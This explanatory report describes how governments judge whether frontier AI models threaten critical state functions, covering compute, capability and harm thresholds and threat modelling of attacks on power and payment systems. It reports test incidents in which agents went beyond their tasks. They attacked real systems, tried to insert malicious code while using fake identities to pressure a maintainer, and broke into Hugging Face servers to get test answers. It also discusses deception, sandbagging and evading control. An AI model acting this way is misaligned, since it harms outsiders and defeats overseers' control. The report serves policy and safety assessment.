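# How governments assess whether an autonomous AI model threatens national security

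## What it means for an AI model to threaten a state

In a national security assessment of an AI model, a government determines whether the model could seriously damage the services a country runs on, and decides what to do if it could. This became a practical question in 2026, when several AI companies and a British government laboratory reported that models had attacked outsiders' real computer systems during tests.

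The assessment concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and solve mathematics, whereas a narrow AI system does only one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. One example of a frontier model is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026. Its strengths include coding, browsing the web and operating other programs through their screens, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A frontier model can be useful for attacks even if nobody built it as a weapon. Anthropic documented its Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a model for a wide range of tasks, and it proved exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, as Chris Meserole, who directs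 an association of six large AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, told the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026).

By itself, a model only turns input into output. An agent is a model that has been given tools and a goal, and that chooses and carries out its own steps. Ordinary software passes the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a command line on an internet-connected computer. The model produces a command, and the software runs it and returns the result as input for the next command. The same model may therefore power a chat service in one setting and break into computer systems in another, so an assessor has to examine it together with its tools and permissions.

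A person who attacks a network on a chatbot's advice still has to type the commands, make sense of the errors and decide what to do next, and few people can do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says full automation would remove that bottleneck and could let attackers work at much greater scale. It cites a 2025 intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions. In February 2026 the experts knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish, but at least one was known by the end of July.

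The change matters most for organisations with weak defences. Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to suffer in particular, because skilled attackers previously didn't think they were worth the effort. Unlike a model that only gives advice, an agent also decides details its operator has not thought about, so it may take a harmful step that no person chose.

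### The functions a state depends on

To decide whether an AI model threatens a state, assessors look for harm to a critical state function, a service whose failure would seriously harm the country's security, economy or government. By this standard, most computer crime does not threaten a state, however costly it is. Official lists help assessors decide which services count. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *National Critical Functions* in April 2019, a list of 55 functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The list includes electricity distribution, water supply, the core network (the central equipment that carries telephone and internet traffic), and payment, clearing and settlement (the process by which banks confirm and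 complete the transfers they owe one another).

This definition includes corruption, so a settlement system that runs all day while recording false balances has failed. An assessor who counts only outages will miss that failure. CISA gives the supply of GPS data to mobile telephone networks as one example of a critical function, and warns that an interruption to one function can cascade across industries.

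Although an attacker has to break into a particular machine, listing functions works better than listing machines and buildings, which American officials tried first. The Department of Homeland Security's database of vital assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and it included petting zoos and water parks along with dams and nuclear plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The entries were also inconsistent. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately. A list of functions avoids these problems and helps the assessor focus on whether a service would continue if one site went down. But the American list of functions is still very broad. It includes "Provide Housing" and "Educate and Train" as well as electricity, and it is hard to see how an intrusion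 into a computer network could quickly deprive a country of housing or education. The assessor has to pick out the functions that an attack through computers could actually stop.

Britain sorts its critical national infrastructure into fourteen sectors, including energy, finance, communications and defence. Data centres were the fourteenth to be added, according to Out-Law's *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action*. The official definition, given in the National Protective Security Authority's *Contact Us* (2025), covers assets, systems and essential workers whose loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services or have a "significant impact on national security, national defence, or the functioning of the state". A lead government department in each sector decides which systems qualify. The two countries' lists overlap heavily, and an assessor could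 work from either.

### Who or what sets the attack going

A model may endanger a function of the state because a person directs it to, because it takes a harmful step that nobody ordered, or because a hostile state has stolen a model or built its own. Assessors have to distinguish these cases because each requires different evidence and a different remedy.

Directed attacks, in which a person supplies the intention, are the best-documented kind of threat. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents to scout targets, break in, move between machines on a network and steal data. Criminals with little skill have sold ransomware written by AI. In such cases, the assessor wants to know how much the model adds to what the person could already do, and how well the developer's safeguards hold. These safeguards are the refusal training, filters,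 monitoring and account checks that limit what users can get from a model.

An unsanctioned action is something an agent does that its operator did not ask for or had ruled out. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, discovered such actions in its own research. AISI had given agents tasks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers can try an attack from start to finish. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August,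 Cyber Daily reported.

Two weeks earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had disclosed a more damaging case. During an internal test, its models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic and Meta had also reported attacks on real systems by models under test. These reports show that an agent ordered to attack one target may attack another, but none describes the failure of a critical state function.

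These cases are harder to separate from directed attacks than the definition suggests, because AISI and OpenAI had both asked for some kind of hacking, though not for what their agents did. AISI also had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had seen no clear need to. Account checks help little here, because the account holder is honest. Protection has to come from containment, monitoring while the agent runs, and the model's training.

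A hostile state with its own copy of a model can avoid all of these safeguards by training the refusals away and running the model where no developer is watching. It may steal the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, or train a model from scratch. Distillation falls between the two, with a developer training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Meserole warned Congress that the student gains the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. His organization's members are the companies whose models others copy, so they have a commercial interest in the warning.

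Governments can partly measure how far behind such a rival might be. AISI compared closed frontier models with open-weight models, which can't be recalled because anyone can download their trained parameters. On cyber tasks, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays that small, a government that finds one company's model dangerous can expect others to have something similar within a year. The comparison covers only published models, and a state may have better ones that it hasn't released.

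### Capability, propensity and opportunity

An assessor has to establish three things about a model: what it can do when testers set it up to do its best (capability), what it tends to do when nobody has asked for the harmful act (propensity), and what access it has to targets, tools and time (opportunity). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses much the same division for loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The division also applies to attacks on critical functions, except that when a person or a state directs the attack, their intention replaces the model's propensity.

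Testers can easily assume they know what a model has the opportunity to do, and some have been wrong. In four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, its model Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Opportunity also depends on how long a model can act before someone stops it. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days earlier.

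The AISI incident illustrates why none of the three (capability, propensity and opportunity) is enough alone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the runs and acted outside the task in nine of them. In the other 34, the same model had the same open internet connection but stayed within the task, so capability and opportunity together did not determine what it did. The comparison is rough, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In the most serious run, the agent had both the propensity and the opportunity, but its attack failed because it could not get its code past a careful maintainer. Without the internet connection, the same model with the same tendencies would have reached nobody outside the laboratory unless it had first broken out. OpenAI's models did break out of a test environment that had no direct internet access. A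 capable enough agent can create part of its own opportunity, which is a reason to test the three together as well as separately.

### Who does the assessing

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the testing. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, formally gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, the power to determine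 which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order creates no power to license or block a release, although the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to one model. In Britain, AISI tests models before public release and can switch off a developer's filters to see how a model behaves without them. It also relies on voluntary collaboration, and it has worked with CAISI on a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the EU AI Office receives reports of serious incidents from companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike test results, these reports arrive after something has gone wrong.

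### Main dates, April to October 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic presents Claude Mythos Preview.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in.
- 4 August: AISI discloses the unsanctioned actions in its tests.
- 3 September: OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra.
- 23 October: AISI publishes its inquiry into why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

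## Choosing the criteria for a dangerous model

Before testing, a government has to decide which models to test and what results would make it consider one dangerous. Laws and company policies use four kinds of criteria: the computing power spent on training, what the model can measurably do, the harm it might cause, and circumstances such as the developer's nationality or a plan to let anyone download the model. Most combine these criteria. California's law uses computing power and company revenue to determine which companies must comply, and deaths and financial damage to define the risk they must manage.

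A good criterion tracks danger, is hard to evade, and lets a developer predict how the government will classify a model. The developer can also tell whether it applies before training ends, while there is still time to secure the model. California's law includes similar tests. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, when the state reviews its definitions each year, it must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

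| Criterion | Known before training ends? | Tracks danger? | Hard to evade? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Loosely, and less well as training methods improve | Partly; copying a stronger model needs little compute | Yes |
| Measured capability | Only by forecast, or by testing unfinished versions | Best of the four | Only if testers get the model's full ability | Only if the threshold is public and precise |
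| Expected harm | No | In principle, but nobody can measure it in advance | No; the developer usually makes the estimate | Poorly |
| Developer's nationality | Yes | Weakly | No; a company can work through a foreign subsidiary | Yes |
| Open release | Yes, if the developer has decided | Only in part; it shows whether a mistake can be undone | Mostly, though thieves can leak a closed model | Yes |

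### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Developers estimate it with a rule of thumb of about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The developer has to choose both numbers and reserve the chips before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the model will exceed a legal threshold, which no other technical criterion makes possible so early.

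President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by what the model could do, and the numerical thresholds applied only until Commerce wrote lasting technical conditions. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished a permanent rule.

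The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and gives it a different legal effect. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The burden is then on the developer to argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

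California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, returned to a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Otherwise, a developer could stop the first stage of training just below the threshold and do the rest afterwards. A company also counts as a frontier developer once it begins training such a model, according to the National Law Review.

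Distillation is a harder loophole to close, because a student model may need only a fraction of its teacher's compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close it by also covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. However, a foreign state that distils an American model in secret won't report it under either law.

### What a line at 10^26 would have missed

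Compute measures how much computation went into a model, and the same amount now produces a much more capable model than it used to. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan is in a position to know this figure. Anthropic has clarified that it includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the discussion forum LessWrong. These models therefore have no uncounted stage of training that would put them over California's threshold.

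In an outside estimate, Vladimir Nesov guessed that one generation of Anthropic's Opus models might have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens of training text for each, or 27 trillion tokens in total. By the formula, training such a model would take 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion, or about 7.3 × 10^25, operations. If the guess is right, that much compute would not have triggered a report under Executive Order 14110 and does not make the model a frontier model under SB 53, but it is about seven times the European threshold.

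A threshold of 10^26 may have caught the most dangerous models. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, and Nesov noted that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest, could have used more compute. If they did, the threshold would have caught Mythos, which proved very good at finding software flaws, but missed the models just behind it. A government could accept missing those models if their abilities stayed the same, but they are improving too.

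The threshold also becomes less useful over time, even if nobody tries to evade it. If better methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with a third of the operations, which is roughly the gain Nesov attributes to new techniques in 2026, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would need only 10^26. A second gain of the same size would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25. To keep catching models of the same ability, the government would have to divide its threshold by three each time, and after two rounds the American figure would be close to the European one. These gains also help a hostile state that wants to train a model in secret, because it can use a smaller and less visible cluster of chips. backslashN drew this conclusion about proposed international agreements, many of which depend on watching large clusters.

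Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number was only ever a first screen to select models for testing, which then shows which of them are dangerous. The laws fit this description. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose more if its model uses 10^26 operations, but does not forbid the model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about risk to inform later policy.

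But a first screen has to err on the side of catching too much. If it flags a harmless model, the government wastes some testing time, but if it misses a dangerous one, that model goes untested. Kaplan's figure shows that a threshold of 10^26 now errs toward missing dangerous models. The European design is better because it has a lower threshold, a way to exempt harmless models and a power to designate models that fall below the threshold. California can only adjust by changing its definitions. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on whether to do so, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

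Some developers have suggested replacing compute with a measure of what training achieved. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, where a value of four means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as an even choice among four tokens. Lower loss generally means a more able model, whatever the training method, so this measure would have captured the efficiency gains that compute thresholds miss.

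Loss has weaknesses too. Kaplan noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with equal loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to carry out attacks. Companies could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observed that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still considered perplexity harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, and thought it could form one part of a larger system of limits. For a government choosing which models to test, loss would be a useful second screen alongside compute.

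### Measured capability

The American federal government has stopped using compute to identify dangerous models and now judges them by what they can do. Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They must also set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Before designating one, the NSA's director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order allowed 60 days for this work, until the start of August 2026.

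This criterion tracks danger better than any threshold for training operations could. It includes a model that can break into a power company's network, even if the model was trained with little computation, and excludes a huge model that can't. But it covers only cyber capabilities and omits biological weapons, persuasion, and a model's tendency to escape its operator's control. It also doesn't distinguish between a model that attacks on its own and one that helps a skilled person work faster. The focus on cyber is defensible for assessing threats to critical functions, since most ways to attack a power grid or a payment system involve computers. Omitting loss of control is harder to defend after the incidents of summer 2026.

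A capability criterion gives less warning than a compute criterion, because nobody can fully test a model before it exists. The order partly makes up for this by letting developers ask the government about models still under development. This also helps companies predict whether a model will be designated, since the threshold is secret and they have no other way to learn whether the model meets it. Designation leads to voluntary early access to the model for the government and selected partners.

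OpenAI has published its own threshold in words, which lets outsiders see what a capability criterion looks like in detail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- When equipped with tools, it can find and develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention. A zero-day exploit is a method of attack that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.
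- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone has given it only a high-level goal.

A model reaches High, the lower level, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls suited to that level.

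Both Critical conditions concern defended systems and require the model to work without human help, so they fit the question this assessment has to answer. But OpenAI does not define how many systems are "many", how well defended a "hardened" system must be, or how much an attack must differ from earlier ones to be "novel". Two honest testers could therefore disagree about the same results. A government that borrows this threshold should define these terms before testing starts, for example by listing the types of control system and the defences that count.

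The wording can also change in use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the two conditions almost exactly. A month later the company released GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the level more plainly as finding unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many "well-protected systems" without "a person guiding each step". This description leaves out the phrase "critical systems", and a model that needs an occasional hint from a person would satisfy it but not the original. OpenAI was probably simplifying the wording for readers rather than changing its policy, but an assessor should work from the original.

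The Preparedness Framework also contains a checklist for deciding which capabilities need a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability if tests can measure it and it could plausibly cause harm that is severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. A government could apply the same criteria to a critical function. For example, an attack that silently corrupts settlement records for months might not count as immediate, but might still qualify because nobody could reconstruct the true balances afterwards.

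Chinese researchers have tied graded responses to a model's capabilities. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that sorts models into three zones. Yellow lines are early warnings, and red lines mark unacceptable risks.

- **Green zone:** the model is below the yellow line, and the developer may release it with routine monitoring.
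- **Yellow zone:** the model has crossed the early-warning line, and the developer should strengthen its safeguards and release it only under control.
- **Red zone:** the model has crossed the red line, and the developer should suspend its development, its release or both.

The developer assigns a model to a zone by considering where it will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which capability would make that harm possible. The same model could therefore fall into different zones in different settings. When the laboratory tested leading models that July, none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. The yellow zone is the framework's most useful idea, because a government with a single threshold gets no official warning until a model has passed it. However, the framework is voluntary guidance for developers, and the Chinese state does not enforce it.

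### Expected harm

A legislature may prefer to define danger by its results. SB 53, for example, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

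New York's legislature set similar thresholds in the RAISE Act. As passed in June 2025, the act defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since become the third state to legislate on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

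Thresholds based on deaths or economic damage describe the harm a country wants to avoid, and voters can understand them without knowing what a floating-point operation is. However, these thresholds vary widely. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that cost a country $20 billion would meet California's definition of catastrophic but not OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

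Expected harm is also hard to use as a test. A laboratory can count how many networks a model breaks into, but it can't observe the deaths that would follow from a release. Under SB 53, the developer has to estimate them. The law sets no standard for the estimate, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly; companies only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage such risks. A company that wants a low estimate can therefore easily produce one. This is why neither state uses harm alone to decide who is covered. In California, a developer faces all the duties only if it passes the compute threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

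The Hugging Face break-in showed that a reporting threshold based on harm can miss an early warning. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered incidents in which a model acted on its own and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

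Counting deaths and property damage can also miss serious harm to national security. An attack that disabled a military communications network for a day might kill nobody and damage no property, but it could matter more to the state than a billion-dollar theft. SB 1047 came closer to what an assessor needs, because its critical harms included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A government writing its own harm criterion should name the functions it wants to protect and specify how long an interruption, or how much data corruption, it would treat as serious.

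### Evading human control

Several texts treat a model's escape from control as a danger in itself. Executive Order 14110 listed three examples of abilities that made a model "dual-use". Two concerned weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyber operations, and the third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition also covered models whose developers had added safeguards, so a company could not avoid it by training its model to refuse harmful requests.

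SB 53 kept the idea by including a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control among the kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, provided that the deaths or damage are large enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, with possible sources including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals and power-seeking.

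These definitions mix capability, such as self-replication, with propensity, such as a tendency to resist correction. An assessor who measures only capability could clear a model that has modest skills but a strong tendency to get round restrictions. Setting a threshold is difficult, because no text states how often a model may deceive its operator before it becomes dangerous, and the answer must depend on what else the model can do. OpenAI, for example, sets no High or Critical level for its "research categories", which include long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and the undermining of safeguards. If a model with long-range autonomy is already High or Critical in another area, though, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment.

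That arrangement would suit a government too. Evading control is most dangerous in a model that can also do serious damage, so the government could step in at a lower level of cyber capability when a model does poorly on control. Executive Order 14409 does not link control results to cyber capability in this way.

### Circumstances of the developer and the release

Some criteria, such as the developer's nationality, have nothing to do with the model's abilities. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Nationality is usually easy to establish and helps indicate whether a government can enforce its rules. It is a weak guide to danger, however, because a model from a friendly country can be stolen and a foreign developer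 can rent computers through a subsidiary.

Open release matters more because it can't be undone, but regulations have often treated open models more leniently. The EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some of its documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The exemption made some sense for models already on the internet, since controlling their export is pointless. A government deciding before release, however, has reason to set a lower capability threshold for open models, because monitoring and account checks will not be available afterward.

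Governments can also use spending as a criterion. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easy to audit and reflects a company's whole programme, so an efficiently trained model would still be covered. A spending threshold would miss a small team that builds on somebody else's open model.

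A model's tools and permissions also matter, and they can change after release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), an international report written largely by Chinese institutions, defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold and a boundary that moves with tools, permissions and operating environments. A threshold therefore has to specify the tools and permissions as well as the model, and a government should repeat its assessment when a developer gives an old model new tools.

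### Combining the criteria

In the United States in late 2026, state laws screen models by the compute used to train them, but the states do not themselves test whether a model is dangerous. The federal government tests for danger, but developers decide whether to take part. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations falls below the states' threshold, so it could escape both checks if its developer doesn't volunteer for federal testing, however capable it is of attacking networks.

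A government starting afresh could close that gap by using each criterion where it works best. A low compute line, at 10^25 or below, would give early notice of upcoming models. A rule based on the developer's spending would catch companies that train efficiently, and a power to designate individual models would cover exceptions such as distilled ones. Capability tests would then decide which models are dangerous. The government would set the main threshold for these tests according to the harm it most wants to prevent, and lower it for models that are openly released or do poorly on tests of control. It would also publish an early-warning level below the main threshold. This system is more complicated than a single number, and developers would find its outcome harder to predict, but a company near the early-warning level would know to expect scrutiny.

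Congress may settle some of this. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced. It would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If it passed in that form, it could displace much of the states' compute screen while Executive Order 14409 remained voluntary, and the federal framework would need its own screen. In November, however, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

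## Tracing how a model could cause a critical function to fail

After choosing which models to examine, a government has to decide which of their abilities to test. It can do this by threat modelling, which starts from a harm, such as a city losing power, and works back through the steps an attacker would have to complete to cause it. Testers can then concentrate on the steps where a model's abilities might determine whether the attack succeeds.

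AI companies already build threat models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how they do it. A government can adapt their practice to a critical function as follows:

1. Choose the function and define its failure exactly, for example a city without electricity for more than two days.
2. List the systems the function rests on, including those that belong to other organisations: control rooms, substation equipment, telephone links, and the suppliers who maintain machines remotely.
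3. State what the attacker wants, how skilled and well funded they are, and what access they start with.
4. Write down the stages between that starting point and the failure.
5. Mark the stages a model could complete alone, those where it would only help a person, and those where it would add little.
6. Match the stages to tests, and revise the threat model when new attacks or test results appear.

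To write down the stages, companies usually start from a ready-made list. One of these, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, has seven phases, which Zhang, Pal and colleagues, in *(Gen)AI Versus (Gen)AI in Industrial Control Cybersecurity*, applied to industrial equipment. It runs from reconnaissance, when the attacker studies the target, to "action on objectives", when the attacker does the intended damage. That last phase is too broad for a national security assessment, because it covers everything between reaching a power company's machines and keeping the lights off. A list of five stages suits the purpose better:

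- getting into the operator's office network;
- crossing from there to the network that controls the equipment;
- working out which changes would stop the service;
- making those changes despite the safety systems;
- keeping the service down while staff try to restore it.

A government needs to add to a company's threat model before using it. The Frontier Model Forum found that company thresholds mostly concern attackers with little skill. The thresholds generally leave out skilled, well-funded groups, even though these may be able to do the most harm. Such groups often work for states, so a national security assessment has to include them.

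### From an office network to an outage

Besides an office network for email, invoices and staff records, a power station or waterworks has operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Many of these are programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that open valves, start pumps or switch circuits. Operators often keep operational technology on a separate network with few connections to the office one, so an intruder who can read the company's email may still be unable to stop a turbine.

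An attacker who reaches a plant's equipment needs specialist knowledge, because the equipment varies by maker and by plant. Alspach (2026) reported in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that this requirement has often discouraged hackers, but that security specialists think AI is making it less of an obstacle.

A successful attack on a plant's controls may not disrupt it for long, because staff can sometimes run the plant by hand. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Some of the other 85% could presumably keep part of their service going, but an assessor should not assume that manual operation will last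 more than about two days unless the operator has practised it for longer.

Redundancy gives further protection. A grid operator can often route power around one failed station, so an attacker may have to disable several at once. Without AI, that would take a large team, but a single attacker could run many copies of an agent.

Recovery time then determines whether an outage becomes a national emergency. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), Siemens Energy contrasts the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a flaw with the months that utilities take to recover. Siemens Energy sells equipment to utilities, so it has a reason to stress the gap. A utility may also keep supplying power while it spends months rebuilding its computers, so the assessor should ask how long it would take to restore the service itself.

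The same reasoning applies to payment systems. An intruder in a bank's office network still has to reach the separate systems that settle transfers between banks. If one data centre stops, a second can take over, but it gives less protection against corrupted data because it may copy false entries along with the true ones. Recovery then depends on how far back the operator must go to find records it trusts.

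Some operators lack even the basic separation. American agencies have tracked a group they believe is linked to Iran, which has reached industrial controllers in water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the group did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the controllers were exposed and accepted its connections. It copied files from them and altered the data on operators' screens. The threat model for such a plant should begin at the third stage.

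Sabin (2026) pointed out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that a failed attack may still interrupt a service, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands. This matters particularly for AI agents, which can easily make many attempts.

### How models perform against industrial controls

The most direct published evidence comes from Cooling Tower, a cyber range on which AISI simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model got stuck on the IT sections, so its failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial controls. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps.

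In May a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The company had not released a new model between the two versions, so a government can't rely on one version's result when it judges the next. Models had completed AISI's 32-step corporate range before any finished the seven-step Cooling Tower, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's difficulty.

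Cooling Tower covers only the middle of the path to an outage. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, and nobody defends the network or tries to restore the service. A completed run therefore shows that a model can get from initial access to the controls of a small, undefended system without human help. A real plant with alarms and engineers on duty would be harder to attack.

The security company Frenos tested planning by giving ten models information about industrial targets and asking them to lay out the steps of an attack, without carrying it out. Sabin reported that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, and the best foreign open-weight model in 36.2%. This spread suggests that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to its skill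 with industrial targets. Frenos did not name the models, so a government can't use the figures to judge any particular one. The company also used simple supporting software, and its co-founder thought that better software could have improved the results.

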